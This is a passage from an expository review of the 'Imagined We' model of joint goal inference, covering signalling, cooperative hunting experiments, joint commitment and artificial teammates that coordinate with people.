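P(action | signal) = the sum, over goals of we, of P(goal of we | signal) × P(action | goal of we)

Here "goal" is the goal the speaker privately knows, and "goal of we" is the goal the members infer from public information. They use Bayes' rule to infer it from signals, as they do from actions, and a goal becomes less probable if the signal would be false for it.

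Hunters who can watch each other already coordinate fairly well without speaking, so a signal often adds little. Suppose Ana can shout "prey 1!" and make both copies of "we" certain that prey 1 is the goal. At the start of the valley hunt, the shout lowers the chance that she and Ben split on the next step from 0.5 to 0.32. After one joint step towards prey 1, it lowers that chance only from 0.36 to 0.32, and after two, from 0.323 to 0.32. If a split loses the pair one unit of utility and a shout loses them 0.1 because it may startle the deer, the shout's benefit on the next step outweighs its loss only at the start of the hunt. A signal is more useful when one member knows something that the others can't see, since they might otherwise converge on the wrong goal.

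### Movements that are easy to read

Ana's first step brings her closer to the deer and also shows Ben where she is going. She might choose a different step to make her destination clearer to him. Maisto, Donnarumma and Pezzulo's *Interactive inference* models such choices with two agents in a small maze. They start at opposite ends, with a red button and a blue button on either side of the centre, and succeed if they both finish at the same button. Each agent assigns probabilities to four joint goals: both press red, both press blue, and the two mixed cases. The agent favours the button that its partner is closer to, plans for both of them, and makes one move of its own.

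The model belongs to *active inference*, a theory that describes the brain as a system for making predictions. An agent of this kind scores each route by how efficiently it leads to the outcome the agent wants and by how much it reduces uncertainty. Because the agent's beliefs are about the joint goal, it can also gain by reducing its partner's uncertainty.

In the first simulation, neither agent knew which button to press. Both gave "both red" and "both blue" a probability of 0.5 and ruled out the mixed cases, so they assumed a single common goal from the start, as the Imagined We does. They often failed in the first rounds. Then both happened to choose the same button, or one followed the other, and they mostly kept to that button afterwards. Over 100 runs of 15 rounds, the average success rate became nearly perfect. The two agents' beliefs were similar at first, but this did not help them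 coordinate because both were equally unsure which button to press. The difference between their beliefs rose while they considered different buttons, and then fell quickly.

The researchers occasionally switched one agent's belief to the other button, and the pair usually needed one or a few rounds to agree again. The model caps an agent's belief in either button at 0.7 at the start of each round. This cap helps the pair recover by keeping the agents from becoming too certain, much as a small chance of a fresh choice does for the hunters.

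The agents learned after each round whether they had succeeded, so they might have settled on a button by trial and error. In a control simulation, they got this feedback but could infer nothing about the goal from each other's positions. They did much worse and kept switching between buttons. Maisto and colleagues acknowledge that giving the feedback more weight might improve these results. The control therefore shows how much watching each other helped the agents in this model, but not that trial and error must fail.

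In the second simulation, one agent, the leader, knew that the correct button was red, and the follower did not. The leader's shortest route to red took three moves, but the first two went along a central corridor that also led to blue. A route round the outside took five moves but headed for the red side from the start. The leader was certain about its own button but initially gave even odds to the follower pressing red or blue. Taking the outer route could reduce that uncertainty by showing the follower that the leader was heading for red.

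The leader's two-move detour is useful because the follower needs a hint early. The follower's own shortest route also takes three moves, and the follower has to choose a side on the third. Suppose it uses inverse planning, with β = 1 and a cost of 1 per move. If the leader takes the corridor, the follower still gives red a probability of 0.5 when it has to choose. If the leader goes round the outside, the follower gives red 0.81 by then, even allowing for the possibility that the leader will turn back. If the follower instead waited one turn in the centre to see which way the leader goes, the pair would finish in four moves instead of five, so the detour makes most sense with a follower who won't wait.

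Over 100 repetitions, leaders strongly favoured the outer route for about the first five rounds. By the tenth round they were more likely to choose the short route, because the followers had become more certain of red. In the one run the paper shows in detail, the pair failed only in the first two of 30 rounds, and the follower hardly ever took a long route. Without the preference for reducing uncertainty, leaders signalled less and pairs took longer to succeed.

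People behaved similarly in an earlier experiment by Pezzulo and Dindo with much the same maze. They were likely to take the short route only when their partner's uncertainty was very low. This supports the model's account of when people signal, although Maisto and colleagues compare the general pattern rather than fitting the model to individual choices.

### One word with several meanings

Speaking takes less effort than making a detour, but a word may describe several things. Stacy and colleagues study this in a grid game with a signaller and a receiver. Only the signaller knows which item is the target. The pair gain 8 if either reaches it and lose 1 for every step. The signaller moves first and can walk to an item, give up, or name one feature of the target, such as "red" or "circle", without a penalty. If she names a feature, the receiver takes a turn.

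A simplified version shows how much a listener can infer from an ambiguous word. Nine squares lie in a row, with identical red circles at the two ends. Ben stands in the middle, four steps from each circle. Ana, who stands one step from the left circle and seven from the right, says "red".

If the target were the left-hand circle, the pair would earn 7 if Ana fetched it and 4 if Ben did. With β = 1, and with giving up worth 0, a cooperative Ana would leave it to Ben with a probability of only 0.047. If the target were the right-hand circle, the pair would earn 1 if Ana fetched it and 4 if Ben did, so she would ask him with a probability of 0.936. If both circles started out equally likely, Ben should give the right-hand one a probability of

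0.936 / (0.936 + 0.047) = 0.952

The answer changes with what Ana can do and see, as long as Ben knows about it.

| Ana's situation | Probability that "red" means the right-hand circle |
|---|---|
| She can walk and sees both circles | 0.952 |
| She can't walk but sees both circles | 0.5 |
| She can't walk, and a screen hides the right-hand circle from her | 0 |

In the second row, Ana would have to ask for whichever circle she wanted, so her request is no longer evidence for one over the other. The toddlers who took account of an adult's full hands made the same distinction. In the third row, Ben can see both circles, but the right-hand one is not public information, so it can't be the joint goal.

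Ben can also consider the words Ana didn't use. Stacy and colleagues take this idea from *Rational Speech Acts*, a model of language in which listeners assume that speakers choose their words to be understood. Suppose Ana says "red" when the items are a red circle, a red square and a green square, and walking distance doesn't matter. "Red" fits two items, but if Ana wanted the circle, she would probably have said "circle", which fits nothing else. Both words for the red square are ambiguous. With β = 4, the value Stacy and colleagues used, she would say "red" with probability 0.119 if she wanted the circle and 0.5 if she wanted the red square. Ben should therefore give the red square a probability of 0.807.

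The Imagined We accounts for both the speaker's choice of words and which partner should fetch the item. Stacy and colleagues compared it with two models that each left one out. In the first, the receiver considered the speaker's choice of words but not who should fetch the item. In the second, the partners divided the items by how far each would have to walk but treated all true words as equally good. The researchers ran each model on 2,000 trials, with two to nine items on the grid, and analysed only those in which the best plan was for the receiver to go.

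With nine items on the grid, the Imagined We earned 71.5% of what a central controller would have earned. The model without word choice earned 19.4%, and the model without shared costs earned 3.7%. The signaller that ignored shared costs came to expect misunderstanding and often gave up. The signaller that ignored word choice kept asking, but the receiver kept going to the wrong item.

Further simulations tested whether deeper reasoning could make up for ignoring shared costs. In deeper reasoning, the signaller considers how the receiver will interpret her, the receiver allows for this, and so on. With six items, the simplest Imagined We pair earned 77.7% of the maximum with a barrier near the receiver and 64.0% with it near the signaller. When the barrier is near the signaller, the receiver is responsible for more items, so a request rules out fewer of them. The pair that reasoned most deeply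 but ignored shared costs earned 50.0% and 44.5% in the same two conditions.

More reasoning generally helped, but not if only one partner did it. In both models, the worst results came from a sophisticated signaller with a literal receiver. If Ben doesn't notice that Ana avoided "circle", he may not realise that by "red" she means the red square.

These results show that short, ambiguous signals can work well between partners who reason in the same way, but not that people reason like this, because a computer played both parts. An earlier abstract, *Intuitive Signaling Through an "Imagined We"*, describes applying the approach to two different studies from behavioural psychology, so it isn't limited to one game. But a direct test of whether people reason this way would need a human receiver and would have to vary what the signaller can reach.

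### Inferring a team's goal from what it says and does

In the game of Ying and colleagues, an outside observer infers which of four coloured gems a human and a robot are trying to get. Only the human may pick up a gem, but the robot can fetch keys, unlock doors and hand things over. At the start, the human may signal with a whole-sentence instruction, such as "Can you unlock the blue door for me?"

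A full model would give the two partners separate minds. The robot doesn't know the goal at first, the human chooses her words to inform it, and the robot may consider why she chose them. Ying and colleagues avoid all this by treating the team as a single agent whose plan produces both the instruction and the movements:

P(goal | instruction, actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(instruction | plan for the goal) × P(actions | plan for the goal)

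Treating a team as a single agent is odd if taken literally, because an agent with one mind would not need to instruct itself. Ying and colleagues acknowledge this, but defend the model as an approximation that takes an observer little computation, and as a natural point of view for a team member who asks what "we" must want, given what we have said and done.

To find the likelihood of an instruction, the program works out the best plan for each gem and keeps only the steps the human would need to mention, such as unlocking a door. It then uses GPT-3, an early large language model, to estimate how likely the human would be to request those steps with that instruction. The program assumes that the human speaks with probability 0.95 if the plan contains such steps and 0.05 if it doesn't.

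In one maze, the human can walk straight to the green gem but needs a door opened to reach any of the other three. Her speaking at all therefore lowers the probability of green from 0.25 to 0.05 / (0.05 + 3 × 0.95) = 0.017, before the observer considers her words. Silence would have raised it to 0.864. Her mention of the blue door then counts against the red gem, which is closer to the red door. That leaves the yellow and blue gems, which the observer can tell apart only from the team's movements.

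Ying and colleagues made 20 animations set in six mazes and showed them to 120 people, half of whom also saw the instructions. At several points in each animation, participants selected every gem they thought was likely to be the goal. The table gives the average probability that people and the model assigned to the true gem.

| Observer | First judgement | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with instructions | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
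| People without instructions | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| Model with instructions | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Model without instructions | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.98 |

The instruction helped observers a lot early on, but they still needed the later movements to identify the gem. People who saw the instructions also agreed more with one another. The model's inferences correlated with people's at 0.965 with instructions and 0.925 without them.

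When the model ignored the instructions, its judgements still correlated at 0.87 with those of people who had seen them. The instructions improved the fit, but movements alone accounted for much of it. The researchers chose the amount of noise in the team's actions to fit the same human judgements, though a wide range of values fit well.

A bigger gap is that the researchers did not test a model with separate minds for the human and the robot. Such a model might make nearly the same predictions for an observer who sees everything. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people combine words with movements than that they think of a team as one agent. The researchers also wrote the instructions themselves, and their model treats each instruction as coming from the best plan. They found that this model can go wrong when the human stands idle for a few extra turns.

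A robot on the team could use the same method to infer the goal, but Ying and colleagues note that it should then leave its own actions out of the evidence. The human already knows which gem she wants, so the robot's moves provide no new information about her goal. Ana and Ben have better reason to count their own steps as evidence, because they are still forming their goal.

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) describes a later system that acts as the assistant. It uses the person's actions to interpret ambiguous or incomplete instructions, then decides how to help. It inferred goals much more accurately and cooperated more efficiently than a program that took instructions literally, one that used actions alone, and GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023. The comparison with GPT-4V is weak evidence about current models.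 The system's judgements about goals and how to help also correlated strongly with those of human raters.

### When the partners doubt each other

In the row-of-squares example, the word "red" fits both circles equally well. Ben favors the right-hand one only because he assumes that Ana tries to limit his steps as well as her own. If she were lazy and tried to limit only her own, she would ask for his help with probability 0.731 when the circle is next to her and 0.999 when it is far away. Hearing "red" from such a partner, Ben would give the right-hand circle a probability of only 0.577.

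If Ben initially thinks Ana is equally likely to be cooperative or lazy, he assigns the right-hand circle a probability of 0.713. Because lazy partners ask for help more often, her request also lowers his probability that she is cooperative from 0.5 to 0.363, even if she is in fact willing to cooperate.

Ana has to allow for Ben's doubts. If she walks the seven steps to fetch the right-hand circle herself, the pair earn 1. If she asks Ben, they earn 4 if he goes the right way and lose 4 if he doesn't, so asking is better only if the probability that he goes the right way is above 0.625. If he takes her literally and picks a circle at random, she should fetch it herself. Two willing partners can therefore fail to use a good signal because one of them doubts that the other will see it as cooperative.

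They don't need much trust to avoid this. If Ben chooses each circle with the probability he assigns to it, asking is worthwhile as long as he assigns a probability of at least 0.2 to Ana being cooperative. But the standard Imagined We can't represent even this doubt, because it assumes that the group exists.

Words that take no effort give Ben little reason to trust his partner, because a lazy partner can say them too. The leader's detour is better evidence. With β = 1, someone walking to the red button for her own reasons would take five moves instead of three with probability only 0.119. If a cooperative leader takes the long route with probability 0.8, seeing her do so raises the probability that she is cooperating from 0.5 to 0.87. The follower learns which button she wants and that she is probably trying to show it, unless she has some other reason for the detour.

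## Joint commitment and the hunting experiments

Partners who have found a common goal still have to keep to it while other goals are available. Tang and colleagues designed their hunting game to test whether people do. The stags ran faster than the hunters, so a team scored well only if its members kept chasing the same stag. Each extra stag gave them another chance to choose different targets. If people keep to a joint goal, extra stags should not lower their score.

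### Three hunters and up to four stags

Thirty-three students played in 11 groups of three. Each student had a separate monitor and used a game controller to push a coloured circle around the field, while a computer controlled the stags. The players could not communicate. Each group played 20 trials with one stag, 20 with two and 20 with four. Teams of Imagined We hunters and teams of reward-sharing hunters played the same game.

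With one stag, the two kinds of artificial hunter are identical because they use the same network. The Imagined We keeps that network when there are more stags, but the researchers trained the reward-sharing hunters afresh for two stags and again for four.

| Measure | People | Imagined We | Reward sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score as stags are added | Higher with four than with one or two | No significant change | Falls with each increase |
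| Share of long touches, two or four stags | Highest | Middle | Lowest |
| Spread of touches, two stags | Middle | Lowest | Highest |
| Spread of touches, four stags | Higher than reward sharing | About the same as people | Lowest |

The scores support the main prediction. The reward-sharing teams' scores fell steadily as the number of stags increased, and the number of stags accounted for 86% of the variance in those scores. For the Imagined We teams, it accounted for 7%, which was not significant. A modest decline could easily go undetected in eleven runs, but the contrast between the two kinds of team is too large to be due to chance.

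People did better than the Imagined We model when there were four stags. Tang and colleagues suggest that this was because people split up, which the model's fixed team of three can't do.

If that explains the higher score, then with four stags people's touches should have been more spread out than the model's. The difference was not significant with four stags, although people's touches were more spread out with two, where their scores had not risen. A simpler explanation is that when there are more stags, one is more often close by. If hunters stand at one end of a valley and the stags are at random points along it, the nearest of one, two or four stags is on average a half, a third or a fifth of the valley's length away. People may have taken advantage of this by choosing a nearby stag together.

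### Long touches and scattered touches

A hunter could score by touching a stag only briefly, which would probably not count as catching it in real life, so Tang and colleagues also measured how long each touch lasted. They called a touch low quality if it lasted one time step, medium if it lasted two, and high if it lasted three or more. People had the largest share of high-quality touches, followed by the Imagined We and then reward sharing.

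The researchers chose this measure after seeing the earlier results, and neither the people nor the models had been told to aim for long touches. Tang and colleagues think the human result may reflect an unspoken agreement to hunt well. It could also come from the controller, since a person who pushes the stick towards a stag may keep pushing for a moment after contact. Trials with one stag would help to distinguish these explanations, because people don't have to agree on a target when there is only one. If their touches were also longer in those trials, commitment to one stag among several could not be the reason.

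To measure how consistently a team pursued one goal, the researchers used the entropy of its touches:

entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here *p* is the share of touches that went to each stag, and the sum runs over all stags. The entropy is 0 if every touch is on the same stag, 1 if two stags get half each, and 2 if four stags get a quarter each. Tang and colleagues conclude that reward-sharing teams were much less consistent than the others, which was true with two stags. With four stags, however, the reward-sharing teams had the lowest entropy, so they were the most consistent on this measure.

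The measure itself may be the problem, because it records which stags a team touched rather than which ones it chased. If three hunters chase three different stags and only one hunter makes contact, the entropy is 0, although the team had no common goal. A team that chases one stag together for half the trial and then switches together to another has an entropy of 1, the same as a team whose members pursue the two stags separately.

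Entropy also tends to be too low when there are few touches. One touch always gives 0. Two random touches among four stags land on the same stag a quarter of the time, so the average entropy is 0.75, compared with 2 over a long series. The reward-sharing teams scored badly with four stags, so this may explain part of their result. But if so, the same measure is weak evidence that people and the Imagined We were consistent. Each hunter's direction of movement would be a better basis for comparison.

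### Replacing one hunter in a recording

In the next test, Tang and colleagues replaced one hunter with a model in recordings of the human games, while the other two hunters and the stags moved exactly as they had before. The stags did not react to the new hunter, so the researchers expected the score to rise. They therefore looked at whether the team still touched the same stags rather than at the score.

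They measured this with *cross entropy*, which is lower when two distributions are more alike. Suppose a human team made 80% of its touches on one stag and 20% on another. A new team with the same split has a cross entropy of 0.72, and a team with the split reversed has 1.92.

Teams with an Imagined We hunter matched the original teams much better than those with a reward-sharing hunter. The difference was 7.67 standard deviations with two stags and 16.65 with four. Psychologists usually call a difference of 0.8 standard deviations large. The result is more impressive because the researchers had not trained the Imagined We on any human movements.

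However, the recorded people could not respond to their new teammate. The model only had to join people who had already settled on a stag, without helping them choose it or keeping them together. A hunter that always ran towards the stag nearest its two teammates might have matched them as well without inferring anyone's goal.

### Faster prey, outside observers and live teams

*Joint Commitment in Human Cooperative Hunting through an "Imagined We"*, which the same group published in the *Proceedings of the Royal Society B* in 2025, extended the work with three experiments. The first varied the speed of the prey as well as their number. People and Imagined We teams kept performing well whatever the number or speed by concentrating on one animal, while reward-sharing teams did not.

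The researchers now recorded catches separately from touches, so performance no longer depended on brief contacts alone. In one example from their data description, a team facing four prey touched one of them 118 times and the other three 3, 5 and 2 times. It made 15 catches, all of the same animal. The entropy of those touches is about 0.51. The researchers chose this single trial to explain the variables, but it illustrates how closely a team can stick to a target with nothing special about it.

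In the second experiment, people watched hunts and rated how much each hunter had contributed to the catch. They gave high ratings to every member of the human and Imagined We teams, including those far from the prey. These ratings would make sense if a distant hunter was closing off an escape route, as Ben does when he blocks the dead-end lane. The researchers take the high ratings as evidence of sophisticated cooperation rather than several individual strategies.

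The ratings do suggest that the hunters had complementary roles, but agents can learn such roles without any idea of a "we". In *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning*, Tsutsui, Tanaka and colleagues (2024) studied artificial predators that learned to hunt together by trial and error. Tsutsui says in Nagoya University's *Cooperative hunting requires less brainpower than previously thought* (2024) that the predators needed nothing like theory of mind, and that cooperative hunting could therefore evolve in more species than biologists had thought. In the 2022 version of the Imagined We, too, a network trained on shared rewards provides the skill of cornering a stag, and the inference about "we" only selects which stag to corner.

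The third experiment replaced the recordings with live games in which people and artificial hunters could respond to each other. Teams that included Imagined We hunters performed much like all-human teams, and people had a similar experience playing in them. As teams included more reward-sharing hunters, both performance and people's experience got worse.

In one of the study's demonstrations, two people start by chasing the same animal, while a reward-sharing hunter always pursues a different one. After a while, one of the people stops hunting with the other, and all three end up each chasing a different animal. The two people had agreed on a joint target, but their agreement did not last without the third hunter's support.

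Live play is much stronger evidence that the Imagined We can cooperate with people than the recordings are. The ratings of experience are harder to interpret because players may dislike any teammate who makes them lose. In a study of the card game Hanabi that Tang and colleagues cite, people rated a partner trained by reinforcement learning lower for teamwork and trust than other artificial partners, even though they scored as well with it. A similar comparison in the hunting game would have to match the two kinds of team on score before asking which people preferred.

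### Reward sharing as a rival

The 2025 study concludes that people cooperate through a joint commitment to one goal, and that sharing rewards is not enough. The evidence against sharing rewards comes from one learning algorithm, MADDPG. It may have failed with four prey because sharing rewards is not enough, or because the task was harder to learn. The reward-sharing network had to learn which prey to chase and how to catch it at the same time, whereas the Imagined We had a ready-made method for choosing the prey and could reuse a network trained with only one.

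The success of Tsutsui and colleagues' predators shows that reinforcement learning can produce collaboration. However, the reward-sharing teams had trouble keeping three hunters on one prey among four, and the predators' success doesn't show whether a different algorithm would do better. Testing several algorithms, each trained until it stops improving, would help show whether the difficulty is general.

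A known weakness of shared rewards is *free-riding*, where a member benefits from the others' work without contributing. Suppose two hunters catch a deer with probability 0.8 and a third raises this to 0.9. Each hunter gets a reward of 1 for a catch, but running reduces the third hunter's reward by 0.15. His help adds 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 to the group's expected reward from the catch but only 0.1 to his own, so he does better by standing still. Even if running didn't reduce his reward, shared rewards could hinder a learning algorithm, because a hunter who did nothing gets the same reward as those who made the catch.

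Tang and colleagues cite earlier work led by Zhao in which MADDPG had difficulty with free riders. They treat this as a related weakness of sharing rewards, but it also affects their own model. The Imagined We takes its one-stag planner from MADDPG, so if a hunter has learned to leave the chase to others, knowing which stag the group wants won't make it join in. Zhao and colleagues also found that MADDPG maximised the group's reward when there was only one target, which is a good reason to use it as the planner in this game.

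Because both conditions use the same planner, the experiments compare reward sharing alone with reward sharing plus a way to agree on a target. They show that agreeing on a target makes a large difference. To test whether inferring the mind of a "we" matters, the researchers would need to compare these hunters with others that also choose a target, but in a different way.

One such rival could use a fixed rule, such as choosing the prey with the smallest total distance from all three hunters. If every hunter follows this rule and sees the same field, they will all choose the same animal at once. This rival would probably do well in a team where everyone used the rule, but less well with people who didn't. Another rival could infer each teammate's target separately and join the majority, so it would usually go after an animal that two people were already chasing. It might cooperate with people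 as well as the Imagined We does.

### Persistence without obligation

Even if people do infer what "we" want, commitment to a goal means more than continuing to pursue it. An Imagined We hunter draws a new goal at every time step and stays on the same prey only because of the evidence from past steps. This persistence resembles inertia, in that the group keeps going in one direction because it was already going that way.

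If Ben turns away late in the valley hunt, Ana may therefore keep chasing an animal she can't catch alone, though not because she has decided to be loyal to him.

The hunters in the standard model also don't resist temptation in the usual sense. Someone who keeps a commitment can notice a better option and still turn it down. If prey 2 suddenly becomes worth four units more to the group, the hunters carry on as before because the model uses its starting prior only once, so their probabilities don't change.

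The hunters could account for the new value by multiplying the odds for prey 2 by exp(4), or about 55, with β = 1. After one joint step towards prey 1, the probability of prey 1 would fall from 0.941 to 0.227, and they would probably switch. After two, it would fall only from 0.996 to 0.824, and they would probably stay. The second step makes them stay because it is further evidence of what "we" want, even if it created no obligation between them.

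Tang and colleagues say that Gilbert's theory directly inspired their model. The table compares her conditions for joint commitment with what the model contains, and lists behaviour that could reveal each condition in people.

| Gilbert's condition | In the Imagined We | What could reveal it in people |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone openly expresses readiness | The model assumes readiness before the hunt starts | Looks, signals or movements at the start |
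| Nobody can cancel the commitment alone | Any hunter can draw another goal at any step | Asking permission or excusing oneself before leaving |
| Each member owes the others their part | No term for what a member owes | Keeping on when leaving would pay better |
| The others may demand that a member continue | No term for a complaint | Protesting or trying to bring the member back |

Gilbert also recognises *personal commitment*. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* summarises her view that once someone decides to do something, reason requires them to do it, other things being equal. The model's goals don't involve even this kind of commitment, because a goal that Ana draws at one step gives her no reason to draw it again, except through the evidence that her step provides.

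The two accounts also differ on whom the commitment binds. Li and colleagues, in their work on memory for a partner's goals, say that the computational account of "we" makes individual contributors replaceable. If Cara takes Ben's place halfway through a hunt, Ana's probabilities for each prey can stay the same. On Gilbert's account, Ben needs Ana's agreement to leave, and Cara owes Ana nothing until she too has expressed her readiness to commit. The replacement test measured how well a new hunter fitted into a team's pattern of movement, which is closer to replaceability than to obligation.

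### Feeling committed

A psychological theory of commitment can require less than Gilbert does. *The Sense of Commitment* (Michael, Sebanz and Knoblich, 2016) proposes a minimal account of when people feel committed in a joint activity. It aims to explain what motivates people to feel and act committed, what leads them to sense an implicit commitment, and how children come to understand commitment. The account starts from the simplest kind of situation that can produce the feeling, so it can cover partners who have never made a promise.

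The Imagined We could be part of such an account because it explains how people who can't talk come to pursue the same goal. But it leaves out the motivation, because Ana's reason to keep hunting never includes Ben's reliance on her. Suppose a hare worth 1 to Ana runs past, while her share of the deer is worth 1.25 and they have a 0.7 chance of catching it. Staying has an expected value of 0.875 for her, so if she considers only her own interests, she should leave.

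Suppose she also gives half as much weight to Ben's expected share, which he will lose if she goes. Leaving is now worth 1 − 0.5 × 0.875 = 0.563, so she stays. This weight represents concern for a partner, which may be part of feeling committed but differs from an obligation owed to him. If Ben tells her to take the hare, he releases her from the obligation, but he still loses as much as before. An experiment could therefore vary whether a partner gives permission to leave while keeping the partner's loss the same.

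Commitment may depend on other people even when someone acts alone. In *Intentional commitment as a spontaneous presentation of self*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues propose that people who stick to their own intentions are presenting themselves to an imagined audience. On this "social inner eye" hypothesis, people learn to be consistent for real partners and then apply the same standard to themselves. The researchers tested it by exposing participants to different social contexts. The group's 2025 experiments found that social context affects how strongly people commit and what they commit to.

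If this is right, inertia is a poor explanation of human persistence, because a change of audience can alter how persistent people are even when their past actions are the same. The Imagined We does not include an audience, so in the hunting game it would assign the same probabilities for each prey to two teams with identical past movements, even if one team believed that its members would meet and discuss the hunt afterwards. An experiment could vary that belief and test whether people who expect a discussion are less willing to change targets.

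### What a defender of the model can say

The best reply to the objection is that obligation is only one part of commitment, and people must be able to hold a joint goal before they can owe it to each other. *Commitment: From Hunting to Promising* argues that commitment applies to more than promises and similar practices, and explains how humans could have hunted together reliably as early as two million years ago. In *Every product needs a process*, Bangerter, Genty and colleagues (2022) similarly object that treating joint commitment as the result of a promise makes its early forms hard to study in animals and young children.

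Tang and colleagues can also point out that, on Gilbert's account, people can express readiness through almost any behaviour. They cite research which found that young children can take eye contact as a sign of commitment to cooperate, and they think coordinated movement could do the same. If two hunters turn towards the same deer and each sees the other do so, their first joint step could start a commitment as well as provide evidence of a goal.

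The model could even produce some of the behaviour that seems to require obligation. In the version with signals, Ana shouts if shouting is likely to improve the hunt, so she has a reason to call Ben back when he wanders off, much as children try to re-engage an adult who stops playing. Heesen and colleagues include such attempts among the possible signs of joint commitment, though they note a debate about whether behaviour can reveal the underlying mental state.

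This reply makes the model a reasonable account of how a group settles on a goal and keeps it. But commitments are most useful when somebody can gain by cheating, and nobody can in Tang and colleagues' game, because every hunter earns a point whenever anyone touches a stag. The other stags could distract a hunter, but she could not keep one for herself. A stronger test would give one player her reward halfway through the hunt, as in the experiments with children and chimpanzees. Imagined We hunters would carry on, but because their model has no term for a private reward, this would not show that they can resist temptation.

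Complaints would help to separate obligation from a wish to restart the hunt. During the hunt, Ana may call Ben back because she needs him to catch the deer. After the last hunt with a partner she will never meet again, a complaint can no longer improve the result, so a model that selects signals only for their effect on the hunt would produce no complaint. If people still protest, and those who left still apologise or try to make up for it, the model lacks something that matters to them. A study that Tang and colleagues cite already hints at this, since three-year-olds who had accidentally broken a promise showed guilt and tried to repair the damage.

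## Artificial teammates that infer a joint goal

Imagined We hunters could join a human team without having trained on human movements. Most artificial teammates learn to cooperate by practising with particular partners, and they often do badly with anyone else. *Zero-shot coordination* is the problem of working with a new partner without extra training or a prior agreement.

*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a guessing game. Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends Bob one of four signals, A to D. Bob gains a point for a correct guess, loses one for a wrong guess, and gets nothing if he passes. Each pair that trains together develops its own code, such as A for 1 and C for 2. If Bob meets an Alice with a random code, his own code gives the right answer a quarter of the time. He then averages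 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 points a round, so he would do better to pass every time.

Bob learns the true number after each of the 16 rounds, so he could work out the new code as he plays. Engineers usually try to teach this skill by training one policy with many simulated partners. Ni and colleagues found that as the number of partners grew, such a policy tended to stop adapting to individual partners and settle on behaviour that worked tolerably with all of them.

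Inferring a joint goal helps when the partners could be pursuing several goals, as in a hunt with four prey. It wouldn't help Bob, who already knows what "we" want and lacks only the code. A learned policy may not respond usefully to a stranger who moves unlike anyone in its training. An agent that infers a joint goal can look for the goal that would make the stranger's movement sensible, then plan its own part, even if it has never pursued that goal with a partner.

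Many tests of artificial teammates don't require them to infer a joint goal. They use versions of *Overcooked*, where both cooks already know that the goal is to serve food, so an agent only has to infer what its partner is doing to achieve it.

### An early test with people

Lim, Tio and Ong (2020), in *Improving Multi-Agent Cooperation using Theory of Mind*, built two artificial cooks for a cooperative kitchen game. Both had access to the orders and chose sub-tasks by soft-max, weighing each sub-task's value against the walking distance. One ignored its partner's intentions. The other used Bayes' rule to infer the partner's sub-task from the partner's last move, starting with equal probabilities for all sub-tasks. If both cooks were pursuing the same sub-task and the partner was closer, the second cook chose a different one.

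The researchers assigned 111 people to play with the first cook, the second cook or another person. Everyone played for 500 time steps in each of five kitchens, without communicating. A dish earned 150 points if the players served it at once, and one point less for every step of delay.

People scored 121.8 more points per kitchen with the artificial cook that inferred intentions than with the one that didn't, a difference slightly smaller than the value of one promptly served dish. Pairs of people scored highest. When the artificial cooks played together, replacing one ordinary cook with an inferring cook added 26.8 points, and replacing the second added another 60.9. A single inferring cook can avoid duplicated work only when it is farther from the job than its partner. When both cooks infer intentions, whichever is farther from the job can leave it to the other.

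Lim and colleagues' artificial cook infers an individual intention, but the program gives it the joint goal, an order for soup. The study also did not compare this cook with one that left each job to whoever was closest, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from inference and how much from the rule for giving way.

In one of the kitchens, some human pairs learned to pass onions across the chopping board, so that one person took a single step and the other took three, instead of one person taking eight. The artificial cooks couldn't discover this because each planned only its own movements. Planning as a "we" might have helped them find it. Bayesian Delegation can represent such a handover as a shared sub-task.

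Most later systems still model partners individually. The survey *Towards Semantic-based Agent Communication Networks* (2026) groups Lim and colleagues' method with others that reason about a partner's mind. One of these, ToM2C, models the other agents' beliefs and intentions. In a target-tracking task with several sensors, it covered 5% to 10% more targets than earlier methods.

### Choosing a policy to suit the partner

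Ni and colleagues combined inference with learned policies. They trained a pool of simulated cooks, adding random rewards for events such as picking up a plate so that the cooks would develop different habits. They then grouped the cooks by how well they played with each other's partners. If two pairs earn 200 points each, and 180 and 140 after swapping partners, their similarity is 320 / 400 = 0.8. Finally, they trained a specialist policy to work with each group.

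During a game, neural networks predict the stranger's next high-level action, such as dropping an onion into a pot. Each group has its own network, and one more is trained on all the groups together. The agent finds the group whose network makes predictions closest to those of the general network, then uses that group's specialist policy.

This agent matched or beat a single policy trained on the entire pool of training partners in six of seven kitchens when the cooks could see the whole kitchen, and in all seven when they could see only part of it. In one of the hardest kitchens, it also gained more than the single policy did as the pool grew from 5 to 75 partners.

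This agent, too, infers only the partner's individual intentions, and representing them as intentions may not matter much, since the average score was similar when the networks predicted the partner's six basic moves instead of 44 high-level actions. All the partners were simulated. The agent generally did better when it used more of the partner's past behaviour, but if a partner changes strategy, their earlier behaviour can point to the wrong policy.

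### Agents that model each other's beliefs

The button-pressing agents of Maisto and colleagues infer a joint goal. In *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025) object that real partners don't always share a goal. Their agent represents its own beliefs separately from those it attributes to its partner. It considers what its partner is likely to do, then what it should do in each case, looking up to three steps ahead.

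The tests used a grid of nine squares. In one task, two agents had to swap opposite corners and would be stuck permanently if they met in the middle. Two agents that did not model each other both took the shortest route and collided. An agent that modelled its partner expected the partner to go through the centre, so it went round. In the other task, both agents knew of the same apple. The modelling agent predicted that its partner would go for that apple, so it searched elsewhere and found another.

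The modelling agent assumes that it knows the other agent's goal and infers the other's beliefs, so the system has no joint goal. It also has no preference for the other's success. It avoids the centre because a collision would stop it from reaching its own corner, so its behaviour is a best response. The experiments show that the method can work, but not how often, because Pitliya and colleagues report no averages over repeated runs. They also paired the agent only with a partner that didn't model it. Two modelling agents might both go round the centre, each expecting the other to use it.

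### Knowing what a partner knows

Language models can describe a partner's beliefs correctly and still fail to act on them. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares these two abilities with a benchmark of 300 tasks. Language models control agents in a simulated house, where each agent has private information, cannot enter some rooms and can send only a few messages. For example, an agent might know which cabinet an object belongs in, but only its partner can reach that cabinet.

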